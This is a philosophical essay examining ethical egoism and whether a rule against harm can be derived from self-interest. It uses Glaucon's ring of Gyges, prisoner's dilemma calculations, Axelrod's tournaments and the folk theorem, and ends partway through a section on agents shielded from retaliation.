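# Ethical Egoism and Whether Rules Against Harm Can Be Derived from Self-Interest

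## What ethical egoism claims and what a rule against harm requires

Ethical egoism is the view that an act is morally right if, only if, and because it best serves the interest of the person who does it. People can have duties to one another, but only where carrying out the duty also benefits the person who has it. The underlying idea is very old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, ancient Greek moral philosophers largely assumed that a person's strongest reason is always to advance his own good. In the twentieth century the novelist Ayn Rand won a mass readership for her own version of egoism, and her books still sell very well, as Balg (2026) notes in *The problem of student egoism and its implications for ethics education*.

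The standard objection to ethical egoism is that it would permit any murder or theft that benefits the person who commits it. Its defenders answer that murder and theft rarely do, because victims retaliate, courts punish and neighbours stop cooperating, so a clear-sighted egoist will accept the ordinary rules against harming others. This reasoning can easily show that most people, most of the time, do better by leaving their neighbours alone. But a rule against harm forbids everyone to kill, injure, rob or coerce anyone, except in self-defence. It binds even people strong enough to ignore their neighbours, and it protects even victims too weak to matter to anybody.

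### Egoism, motives and selfishness

People use "egoism" for several different claims, and one case helps to separate them. Suppose a woman has borrowed a thousand pounds from a friend, with no paperwork, and could plausibly deny the loan.

Psychological egoism is a claim about motives: each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. If the woman repays, a psychological egoist will say that she did it to keep the friend or to avoid guilt. This doesn't settle whether she should have repaid. Ethical egoism is the view that she morally ought to repay if repaying would leave her better off than anything else she could do, counting the friendship, her reputation and her peace of mind. If keeping the money would leave her better off, she ought to keep it. If two acts would serve her equally well, either is right, and she need only do one of them. Rational egoism is the same claim about what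 one has reason to do, rather than what one morally ought to do. A rational egoist can grant that the woman has a moral duty to repay and still hold that she has no good reason to if repaying would leave her worse off overall.

Everyday selfishness is different from egoism. A selfish borrower keeps the money because he wants it now, and loses a friend who was worth far more to him. An egoist of either normative kind would call that a mistake. Balg points out that even a committed egoist looks after his family and friends and helps other people as long as he can expect to benefit in the long run.

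Ethical egoists are usually rational egoists too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) observes that few if any ethical egoists think morality consists in self-interest while the strongest reasons for action lie elsewhere. Much of the argument about harm is therefore about reasons for action, and anyone who believes that the best moral theory must tell people what they have most reason to do can apply the results to ethics.

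Many people arrive at ethical egoism through psychological egoism, the thesis that people can act only out of self-interest. They reason that if this is true, nobody can have a duty to act otherwise. But the thesis is doubtful, since a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades does not seem to be pursuing his own welfare. A psychological egoist can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, but this makes the thesis true by definition. It also makes him just as selfish as a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade.

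The usual argument from psychological egoism to ethical egoism relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can". A person can do an act only if she believes it is in her interest; she morally ought to do an act only if she can do it; so she morally ought to do only what she believes is in her interest. Tilley (2025), in *Psychological Egoism and Ought-Implies-Can*, shows that "can" has a different meaning in each premise. In the psychological premise it means having every belief and desire needed to form the intention, while in the moral principle it means that the act is among one's options. A driver whose attention lapses may briefly lack a belief he needs in order to brake for a red light, but braking is still within his power and he is still obliged to do it. So even if psychological egoism is true, the premises support only the weaker conclusion that a person ought to do an act only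 if she believes, or could reasonably come to believe, that it is in her interest.

Tilley's *Does Psychological Egoism Entail Ethical Egoism?* (2022) explains why even the stronger conclusion would fall well short of ethical egoism. The conclusion gives a necessary condition for duty but not a sufficient one. It concerns what people believe is in their interest, whereas ethical egoism concerns what actually is. It also requires only some benefit to the agent, whereas ethical egoism requires the greatest benefit. Under both premises, a woman who thinks that giving away half her income would benefit her slightly could still have a duty to do so, even if keeping the money would benefit her more. Ethical egoism therefore needs separate support. Tilley also rejects the common claim that psychological egoism would refute ethical egoism, because the usual arguments for that claim rely on the same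 ambiguity.

### What counts as self-interest

Philosophers disagree about what a person's interest consists in. Hedonists say it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Robert Nozick challenged this view by imagining a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse the machine, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Desire theorists say that a person fares well when she gets what she wants. An egoist who accepts this view has to count only self-regarding desires. Otherwise a soldier's wish to save his comrades would count as part of his own interest, and every deliberate act would be self-interested. On objective accounts, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or virtue, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Hybrid theorists add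 that such things benefit her only if she also enjoys or desires them.

The choice of theory affects what a wrongdoer loses. On the hedonist account, a thief who feels no remorse and escapes detection has lost nothing. If virtue is part of a person's good, every theft harms the thief, though an objector may ask why the thief should accept that account of what is good for him. The argument from retaliation and lost cooperation avoids this dispute because it relies on death, injury, poverty and isolation, which are bad for people on practically any theory.

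An argument from self-interest to a rule against harm deliberately leaves out concern for others, because it is meant to convince people who do not already care. A premise that people mind one another's suffering would persuade only those who do mind. Leaving this concern out does not require believing that people actually lack it. Contractarians, who derive moral rules from what people would agree to for their mutual advantage, often place the same restriction on the parties to their hypothetical agreement. David Gauthier, the Canadian philosopher who developed the most influential modern version of the theory, called preferences that take no interest in the other party "non-tuistic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the theory can then rely on two motives, which Jan Narveson named in 1988. Each of us is vulnerable to attack by others, and each of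 us can gain by cooperating with them.

Hubin objected in 1991 to the assumption that bargainers do not care about one another. Actual people do care about others, on this view, and so may be unwilling to keep terms drawn up for people who do not. Dimock, by contrast, argued in 1999 that letting fellow feeling into the bargain lets others exploit it, and that women would suffer most, since most cultures train girls to put other people first. It is harder to decide how to treat spite. Gauthier and John Rawls both set envy and vengefulness aside as irrational, but these feelings are common, and someone who would accept a loss to see an enemy ruined is just the sort of person people want a rule against harm to restrain.

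### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why it is difficult to get self-interested people to leave one another alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering it in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two accomplices to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, in which each party does better by making the selfish move whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both make it than when neither does. Here the selfish move is harming the other person, and higher numbers mean better results for the person receiving them.

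| | B refrains from harm | B harms A |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains from harm** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A harms B** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 5 by harming. If B harms, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by harming. A does better by harming in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore harm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained.

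An ethical egoist has to accept the awkward verdict that each party acts rightly in harming the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Egoists want a rule against harm because each party gains more from the other's restraint than they lose by their own. B's restraint is worth 3 to A if A also refrains and 4 if A does not, while A loses only 2 by refraining if B refrains and 1 if B does not. Mutual restraint is therefore a good trade, and Gauthier made the game central to his moral philosophy because it has this property. But A would do better still if B kept to the trade and A did not, so a defender of the derivation must find something outside the table that makes cheating less attractive. The table also covers only a single encounter between two people who can hurt each other equally, and the numbers would change if the encounter were repeated or one party could do more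 harm.

### Glaucon's challenge

Plato set out most of the problem more than two thousand years before anyone drew the table. Book II of his *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, reprinted in The Connected Corpus' *Plato's Republic Book II*, 2023) opens just after Socrates has defended justice against Thrasymachus, who thinks that injustice pays. Glaucon, Plato's brother, finds the defence too easy. He does not believe that the unjust life is better, but he argues for it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will have to answer properly.

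According to the theory Glaucon relays, people naturally think it good to do wrong and bad to suffer it, and the suffering is worse than the doing is good. Those who have experienced both, and cannot do wrong without suffering it, make a pact to give up both. Law begins with this pact, and they call what the law commands "just". Justice is a compromise between the best condition, which is doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, which is suffering wrong with no power of revenge. This closely fits the table, where impunity is the 5, helplessness the 0, the lawless state in which everyone does and suffers wrong the 1, and the pact the 3. The payoffs also fit the claim that suffering wrong is worse than doing it is good, since an attack that breaks mutual restraint gains the attacker 2 while the victim loses 3. But Glaucon adds a case that the table leaves out. A man with real power to do wrong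 would never make such a pact, "for he would be mad" to do so. Histories of the social contract, including *Contemporary Contractarian Moral Theory*, trace the idea back to this speech.

Glaucon next argues that those who keep the pact keep it unwillingly. He tells of an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, a shepherd in the king's service, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king with her help and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would take what they liked from the market, enter any house, and kill or set free whomever they pleased.

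Glaucon's prediction that anyone with the ring would steal is open to doubt. The psychologist Daniel Batson found that people who felt strong empathy for someone in need helped no less when they believed that nobody would know. Helping in a laboratory is very different from passing up a kingdom, but even if Batson's result held for kingdoms too, it would not support the egoist's derivation. A man who wears the ring and leaves the market stalls alone out of sympathy or principle is acting on considerations that an egoist does not accept as reasons in their own right. The derivation depends on whether the wearer has anything to lose by stealing, and in Glaucon's story he does not.

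Glaucon then supposes that the two men's reputations are swapped. The perfectly unjust man has a reputation for perfect justice, which brings him high office, a wife from any family he chooses and profitable partnerships. The perfectly just man has a reputation for the worst injustice, which he keeps until he dies by crucifixion. Glaucon thinks only a comparison like this can show whether justice benefits the just person, apart from what others give him for seeming just. Plato answers that injustice ruins the soul of whoever commits it, a claim he defends for much of the rest of the dialogue.

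The speech raises four questions that apply to any argument deriving a rule against harm from self-interest.

A rule that forbids everyone to kill has to bind the strong man too, but Glaucon's pact binds only the people who had reason to make it, and he had none.

In Glaucon's account, the parties to the pact earn protection by giving up something the others fear. He does not mention people who can suffer wrong but cannot do any, and nothing in his account gives the parties a reason to include them.

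If people agree not to harm each other only because they fear reprisal, the agreement stops binding anyone who can do harm undetected. Plato's example is the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible when he turns it.

Glaucon sorts good things by why people want them. People want some, like harmless pleasures, for themselves. They want others, like health and sight, both for themselves and for their results. They put up with a third kind, like exercise, medical treatment and moneymaking, only for the results. Socrates places justice with health, but Glaucon replies that most people place it with medical treatment. If they are right, a man refrains from killing his neighbour for the same kind of reason that he takes medicine.

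## The argument from reciprocity and self-protection

In his 1986 textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, James Rachels, an American philosopher who rejected ethical egoism, fairly described how egoists arrive at ordinary duties. If people habitually harm others, others will become less reluctant to harm them. Neighbours will shun them and refuse them favours, and they may go to prison for serious offences. Not harming others is therefore to a person's own advantage and so, for an egoist, a duty. Rachels derives the duties to tell the truth and keep promises in the same way, since people stop trusting a known liar and stop keeping promises to someone who breaks his own.

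The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more general version called the "cooperation argument". Each person needs others' cooperation to get goods such as defence and friendship. If he acts as though others count for nothing, they will not cooperate with him and may attack him. So he does best by acting as if they count, provided they do the same for him.

Applied to harm, the reasoning goes like this:

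1. I need other people not to attack me.
2. I also need their cooperation.
3. If I harm people, they and those who hear of it will retaliate or stop cooperating with me.
4. I would lose more that way than I would gain from the harm.
5. So I do best to refrain from harming people.
6. The same holds for everyone else.
7. So everyone ought to refrain from harming people.

Hardly anyone would dispute that people need to be safe from attack and need each other's help. The hard questions are what happens to someone who harms others and whether he loses more than he gains. The argument depends on this comparison, though its defenders often leave it unstated. If the victims retaliated but the wrongdoer lost less from the retaliation than he had gained from the harm, an ethical egoist would have to say that he acted rightly.

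### Wanting a rule and keeping it

The argument conflates the claim that I benefit if others obey the rule against harm with the claim that I benefit if I obey it.

Almost everyone benefits when other people obey rules against harm. A shopkeeper in a town of ten thousand is far better off if the other 9,999 do not rob, beat or kill him. But he has this benefit whether or not he robs anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's restraint is worth 3 or 4 points to A, and A still does 2 points better by harming B when B refrains. The shopkeeper can consistently want the rule, vote for a police force to uphold it, pay his share of the wages, and still rob a customer.

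People often ask "What if everybody did that?" to show that self-interest forbids harming others. A shopkeeper would be much worse off if everybody robbed, but his robbing one customer does not cause everybody to rob, and an egoist judges an act by its effects on himself. Kant and his followers have other grounds for taking the question seriously, which an egoist doesn't share.

Narveson's *Ethical Egoism* (1996) has the same gap. It describes moralities as devices for getting results that nobody can get without the cooperation of others. A self-interested person will accept a restriction only if it also binds everyone else and leaves him better off, so moral principles are those that each person can accept, given his own interests, "if all comply". Narveson concedes that some people won't comply, and answers that non-compliance leads to war, which is worse for all. General non-compliance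 may well lead to war, but one robbery in a peaceful town does not. Narveson's reasoning shows which rules a self-interested person would like everyone to follow, but not that he should follow them himself when everyone else will comply anyway.

I benefit when other people refrain from harming me, but this gives me a self-interested reason to refrain from harming them only if they would react to the harm. The claim that harming others damages the person who does it from within is a separate argument. If I harm you, and you or your friends harm me in return or stop dealing with me, I lose some of the benefit of your restraint. If nobody reacts, I keep all of that benefit and whatever I gained by harming you. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often people deal with one another again and how reliably they find out who harmed them.

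### Repeated dealings

Suppose A and B face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before in each round. Each gets 3 if both refrain from harm and 1 if both harm. If only one harms, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. B refrains until A harms him, then harms A in every later round.

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that A gives to the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both the chance that there will be a next round and any preference A has for getting things sooner. If *w* is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, a point in the round after that is worth 0.81, and so on.

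If A refrains in every round, he gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).

If A harms B now, he gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Refraining does at least as well when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to 4*w* ≥ 2.

So *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is what A gains by harming B once, and the bottom is the difference between A's payoff from exploiting B and his payoff from being at war with him. If A values the next round at least half as much as this one, he does at least as well by leaving B alone.

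If B retaliates more mildly, A has to care more about the future. Suppose B only copies whatever A did in the previous round. A can then alternate between harming and refraining, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Always refraining is worth at least as much only if *w* is at least 2/3.

Both calculations assume that B always knows who harmed him. In practice he may not, as when money disappears from a room that six people have passed through, or a barn burns down at night. Let *d* be the chance, each time A harms someone, that others find out it was him. Until they do, they keep treating him as a decent neighbour, so he gets 5 each time. Once they find out, he gets 1 in every later round.

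Let *V* be the value to A of harming in every round, starting from a clean reputation. He gets 5 now. With probability 1 − *d* he starts the next round with his reputation intact, which is again worth *V*. With probability *d* he starts it as a known enemy, which is worth 1/(1 − *w*). So:

*V* = 5 + *w*[(1 − *d*)*V* + *d*/(1 − *w*)]

With *w* at 0.9, being a known enemy is worth 10, and the equation becomes *V* = 5 + 0.9(1 − *d*)*V* + 9*d*. Solving for *V* gives *V* = (5 + 9*d*)/(0.1 + 0.9*d*).

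Refraining in every round is worth 3/0.1 = 30. It beats harming when 30(0.1 + 0.9*d*) > 5 + 9*d*, which simplifies to 18*d* > 2, or *d* > 1/9.

| Chance that others identify A after each harm | Value of harming every round | Value of refraining every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43.9 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 37.6 | 30 |
| 1/9 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 24.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 14 | 30 |

The one-in-nine threshold is low, which helps the defender of the argument, because most people who regularly hurt those around them run a much higher risk of being found out. But if 0.9 is simply the chance of another round, a man who harms at the break-even point, *d* = 1/9, has a five-in-nine chance of eventually being found out, and he still does as well on average as his honest neighbour.

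For these payoffs, *d* must exceed (1 − *w*)/*w*, a threshold that rises from 1 in 99 when *w* is 0.99 to 2 in 3 when *w* is 0.6. Someone about to leave town who gives the next round a weight below 0.5 does better by harming, even if everyone is certain to know.

The threshold also depends on the sizes of the gain and the punishment. It equals (1 − *w*)/*w* multiplied by the gain from one harm and divided by the loss in each round after discovery. In the example the gain and the loss are both 2, so they cancel out. If discovery means prison, and a round in prison is worth −5 instead of 1, the loss is 8 and the threshold drops from 1/9 to 1/36, so courts make the egoist's argument considerably stronger. But if one harm brings in 21 instead of 5, the gain is 18 and, with the ordinary punishment, the threshold rises to 1. Even certain discovery then leaves the egoist indifferent between harming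 and refraining, and for any larger gain he ought to harm.

Slow detection has the same effect as unreliable detection. Suppose others are certain to find A out, but only after he has harmed them for several rounds. With *w* at 0.9, he loses by harming them if they react after six rounds and gains if they react after seven.

People must also be unsure when their dealings will end. If A and B both know which round is the last, neither has anything to fear after it, so both harm in it. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they harm in that round too, and so on back to the start. Real people don't always reason this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, and both cooperated in sixty of the rounds. But this doesn't give an egoist a reason to spare someone he knows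 he will never see again. He asks only what would be best for him, and people's habit of cooperating near the end makes them easier to exploit.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence that self-interested parties can learn to leave one another alone comes from Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. In his 1981 paper *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, he asked, almost as an ethical egoist would, when people would start to cooperate "in a world of egoists without central authority".

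In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the design. Fourteen programs each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of themselves and a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the most total points won, whether or not it had outscored any particular opponent. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected, the game theorists' word for harming, would get 200 each.

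Tit for tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, and the random program came last with 276. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. The lowest-scoring of the eight averaged 472, and the best of the others averaged 401.

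Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 entries. The designers all knew how the first tournament had gone, but this time they did not know how long the matches would last. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, although in practice Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributed the success of tit for tat to four properties: it avoids unnecessary conflict, retaliates when provoked, forgives afterwards, and behaves clearly enough for the other player to adapt to it. He was surprised to find that prompt retaliation worked better than being slow to anger. A player who gets away with defecting for a while learns that defecting is worthwhile. Tit for tat also never scores more than the opponent it is playing, since it defects only in reply. An egoist has no reason to mind this,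 because he wants as many points as he can get and doesn't care if someone else gets the same.

Axelrod found the same pattern on the Western Front in the First World War. Small units faced each other across the same stretch of ground for long periods, and the soldiers often disobeyed their commanders and stopped shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. One soldier explained in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road behind the enemy's trenches, crowded with ration wagons, but that the enemy would then do the same to theirs. In one section both sides left the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers treated places marked with a flag as out of bounds.

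The restraint between these enemy soldiers comes close to a real-life rule against killing derived from fear of reprisal among people who have no affection for one another. But such a rule can be narrow. The soldiers held back because the same men would still be opposite them the next day and could shoot back. That gave them no reason to spare an enemy they would meet only once.

Conditions in the tournaments were nearly ideal for the argument. Every program could see every move its opponent made, so no program could harm another in secret. The chance of another round was over 0.996. By the same arithmetic that gave one in nine, harming others in such a setting would be in one's interest only if the victims identified the culprit less than one time in 288.

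### What later work changed

Axelrod's results made tit for tat famous as a general strategy for cooperating with others. Later researchers have largely undermined that reputation, but the basic point about reciprocity has held up.

Rapoport and colleagues reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%. The eight "nice" programs, which never attack first, still won 99.7% between them. The result is therefore good evidence for not attacking first, but much weaker evidence about which nice program is best. Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored, which puts tit for tat last because it can't outscore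 anyone. That ranking may matter in sport, but it is the wrong measure for an egoist, who wants a high score whether or not others score higher.

Axelrod's final code for his second tournament did not survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original entries running again and played the whole tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but another run could easily have produced a different winner.

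They then gave each move a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite. Overall cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost its lead. A tit-for-tat player retaliates against an accident as though it were an attack, so two of them can keep punishing each other for a single slip. People in ordinary life misread one another far more than 1% of the time, so anyone who relies on retaliation to keep the peace also has to expect feuds that nobody wanted.

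Knight and colleagues also added 209 newer strategies, bringing the field to 272. Almost all the leading programs had now learned their strategies through machine training, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. The top programs cooperated closely with each other but not with lower-ranking opponents, and seem to have done well partly by exploiting the weaker ones. This is more troubling for the egoist's argument than tit for tat's loss of first place. In Axelrod's original field, most of the other entries could retaliate, so cooperating with nearly everyone was a good strategy. In a more varied field, the most successful programs cooperated with those that would retaliate and took advantage of the rest. In *A new preprint* (2025), a summary of the work, Knight writes of Axelrod's second tournament, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

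The newest simulations give more reason to think cooperation can last. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations in which players copied others who were earning more and occasionally changed strategy at random. In populations of 100 with few random changes, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. In populations of 1,000 with a 1% rate of random change, players reached the highest possible payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas he tried, even though their strategies depended only on the previous round.

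Nowak also explains why cooperation tends to collapse in smaller populations. When everyone refrains from harm, strategies that wouldn't retaliate do just as well as those that would. The lenient strategies can then spread by chance until a player who harms others goes unpunished. Larger and more varied populations resist this drift for longer. The egoist's argument has the same weakness. If people refrain from harm only for fear of retaliation, their restraint depends on others being ready to retaliate, and a long peace gives nobody a self-interested reason to stay ready.

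Nowak's simulations show which strategies spread through a population. To work out what is best for himself, a person still has to consider his own chances of meeting the victim again and of being recognised, and the simulations don't change that calculation.

### The folk theorem

A further difficulty is that repeated dealings can sustain many other arrangements just as well as they sustain mutual restraint, even if everyone is patient and violators are always caught. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them before anyone published it.

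The folk theorem concerns equilibria, arrangements in which no party can do better by changing only his own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee himself at least 1 per round by always harming. Under the folk theorem, any pattern of play that gives each player more than 1 on average can be an equilibrium if the players give enough weight to the future. Mutual restraint, which gives each player 3 per round, can therefore be an equilibrium, but permanent mutual harm, which gives each exactly 1, is also one.

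Self-interest can also sustain lopsided patterns. Suppose A harms B in every third round and B never harms A. Both know that if either departs from this pattern, the other will harm him in every round from then on. Over three rounds A gets 5, 3 and 3, and B gets 0, 3 and 3. B's average is 2, and he would much prefer equal restraint. But if he puts up with the harm when it comes, then with *w* at 0.9 the rest of the game is worth about 18.9 to him. If he hits back, he gets 1 in that round and every later one, which is worth 10. He would also lose by striking in a peaceful round, because he would get 5 once and then 1 in every later round. So B's best course is to keep putting up with the harm, and an ethical egoist has to say that A acts rightly every time he harms B.

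A can make B even worse off. If both players are patient enough, A can harm B in almost two-thirds of all rounds before B would do better to fight, even though they have the same payoffs and the same power to retaliate. Similarly, a gang can take regular payments from a shopkeeper who could make real trouble for it but would lose more than he gained by fighting.

Even the appeal of mutual restraint depends on the particular payoffs. If the payoff for harming someone who refrains were 8 instead of 5, two players who took turns harming each other would average 4 per round, against 3 for mutual restraint. Nowak included games of this kind, and in them his populations settled on perfect alternation. Self-interested players are not especially drawn to a rule against harm, and will settle into regular harm if it gives them all a higher payoff.

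In a group of more than two people, the threat of losing others' cooperation can directly encourage harm. Suppose that villagers shun anyone who trades with a certain family, and anyone who fails to do the same. Each villager then has a self-interested reason to join in the shunning, and it is the same reason the cooperation argument gives for not stealing. Disapproval can therefore deter kindness as well as cruelty, depending on what people disapprove of.

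Rasmusen (1992) extended this result, showing that equilibrium puts "virtually no restrictions on observable behavior" over any finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game. Almost any sequence of harm and restraint over a hundred rounds would be consistent with all the players being perfectly rational egoists.

A defender of the argument can answer that some equilibria are much better than others, and that sensible people will look for one that is good for everybody. They may, but in the lopsided case A has no reason to move to equal restraint, which would cut his average from 3.67 to 3, and B can't move there alone. The worst case, in which everyone always harms, is even harder to leave. Axelrod points out that someone who begins to cooperate alone there cannot prosper, since he gets 0 instead of 1. Small groups can start cooperating if their members deal with each other often enough, but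 a lone egoist in a lawless place ought to harm like everyone else. Hobbes concluded that people in that condition need a state to escape it.

### Harm that does pay

Rachels objects that the argument shows at most that harming others is *usually* against one's interest. Sometimes a person can benefit overall from harming someone, and in those cases an egoist has no duty to refrain, although the ordinary rule against harm still applies.

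In later editions of his textbook, Rachels mentions a pharmacist who made money by diluting the drugs he supplied to cancer patients. The patients were already very ill, so hardly anyone would have suspected the drugs when they got worse. The profit was large and the risk after each sale was small, which is the combination that the threshold formula identifies. The pharmacist was eventually caught, and an egoist may cite this as proof that such harm is against self-interest, but it shows only that it was against his. If he had made his money and retired, his conduct would have been no better, and ethical egoists would have to call it right.

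A better egoist reply is that people often misjudge their chances of getting away with harm, so an egoist may do better to adopt a firm policy of never harming anyone than to weigh each opportunity. Suppose that whenever he is tempted he puts the chance of discovery at 0.05, but the true figure is sometimes 0.2. With *w* at 0.9, a life of harming is worth 7.6 more than refraining if his estimate is right, and 5.7 less if the true figure is 0.2. The firm policy is therefore better if he is wrong more than about 57% of the time. Some people probably are that bad at judging risks, and heavy punishments lower this threshold. This is a good argument for caution, but it is weaker for someone with a long record of judging such risks well, and it gives nobody a reason to refrain when the chance of discovery really is close to zero.

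A stronger version of the reply is that people may get the full benefits of cooperation only if they stop being egoists and come to care genuinely about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for doubt. First, other people usually can't see someone's true motives and often don't care about them, so anyone who behaves well for long enough will be trusted. Second, someone who has genuinely converted can no longer make an exception when morality demands an uncompensated sacrifice. It is therefore safer to remain an egoist and cooperate in most cases. Gauthier's theory is largely an attempt to show that this conclusion is wrong.

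Later goodwill cannot make up for some sacrifices, such as the loss of the agent's own life. If a man will die unless he pushes an innocent stranger out of a lifeboat, he is better off pushing him, however angry the survivors will be, so long as they will not kill him for it. The rule against harm still forbids this, because its exception for self-defence doesn't cover a stranger who hasn't attacked him.

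The exceptions also undermine the step from "I do best to refrain" to "everyone ought to refrain". Narveson distinguishes two kinds of egoist. A first-person egoist called Jim thinks everyone ought to do whatever is best for Jim, so he can easily say that everyone ought to refrain from harming him, but nobody else has any reason to agree. A general egoist thinks Jim ought to do what is best for Jim and Sheila what is best for Sheila. Ethical egoism is a view of this general kind, so Jim's interest in being left alone gives Sheila no reason to leave him alone. She ought to refrain only if refraining is best for her, which depends on how likely she is to meet him again, how likely he is to find out, and what he or anyone else could do to her. These facts differ between people and change over a lifetime. Narveson concludes that rational egoists would drop egoism as a moral theory and adopt rules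 of mutual restraint instead, but this again shows only which rules they would want others to follow.

The argument does show that harming people is usually against the interests of those who will deal with their victims or neighbours again and whom others can identify. This covers most people most of the time, and it probably explains a good deal of everyday peace between people who don't much like each other. But the argument gives no reason to spare someone whose injuries nobody would avenge or even notice, and no reason for restraint to anyone strong enough to withstand whatever his victims can do. When harm is done in secret, the argument applies only to the extent that the secret is likely to come out. Even where it holds, a person's reason for not harming his neighbour is the trouble he would bring on himself, so he would lose that reason if the neighbour could no longer cause him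 any trouble.

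## Agents who can harm without fear of retaliation

In the payoff table, the 1 that each party gets when both harm reflects the other's power to cause trouble. For A, it covers everything that follows once B has turned against him, including injuries, burned crops and lost trade. Both parties have had the same payoff so far, which makes them equally dangerous to each other. If A is stronger, his payoff from mutual harm should be higher, because B's attacks hurt him less and he can go on taking what he likes from B.

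Suppose A gets *P* in each round of open hostility and his other payoffs are unchanged. B again refrains until A harms him and then harms A in every later round. Refraining is worth 3/(1 − *w*) to A, and harming B is worth 5 + *Pw*/(1 − *w*). Refraining does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *Pw*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 2/(5 − *P*).

| What A gets per round in open hostility | Weight on the next round at which restraint breaks even | Chance of discovery at which restraint breaks even, if the weight is 0.9 |
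|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 2.5 | 4/5 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1 | none |
| 4 | none | none |

Nobody gives the next round a weight as high as 1, so when *P* is 3, A does better by harming B. He gets 2 extra points in the first round and loses nothing afterwards. When *P* is above 3, he gains in the first round and in every later one, so the more he cares about the future, the more reason he has to attack.

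The last column combines strength with secrecy. At a weight of 0.9, an A whose payoff from hostility is 2 can take twice the risk of discovery that an ordinary person can before harm stops being in A's interest.

Weakness also changes what B has reason to do. Between equals, B gets 1 by hitting back and 0 by putting up with harm, so he hits back. Suppose A is much stronger, and fighting him leaves B with −1. B then does better to submit, and if A knows this, he can harm B in every round and get 5 each time. Even a war that would leave A worse off doesn't deter him if B has no reason to start it.

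In other cases B can get A to hold back only by accepting some harm. Suppose hostility gives A 4 and B 0. Equal restraint gives A only 3, so he has no reason to accept it, but he will accept an arrangement in which he harms B in more than half of all rounds. B then averages less than 1.5, which is still better for him than hostility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who could easily save a drowning person has a duty to do so even if neither she nor anyone watching will ever be able to repay or punish him. Under ethical egoism, he has no such duty. By the same reasoning, egoism would not forbid him to push her in if nobody could ever make him regret it.

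### Ways of being shielded

An agent is shielded if the people he harms cannot effectively punish him, expose him or deprive him of anything he needs. The same person can be shielded from some people but not others. A medieval lord, for example, may have had little to fear from a peasant but a great deal to fear from the king.

Superior force raises *P*. An agent who relies on it can act in the open, and may even want others to watch.

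Secrecy lowers the chance of discovery without changing *P*. The ring of Gyges is the extreme case, but an ordinary poisoner or embezzler has some of the same protection. He does not need to be strong, but he has to keep the secret for as long as anyone could punish him.

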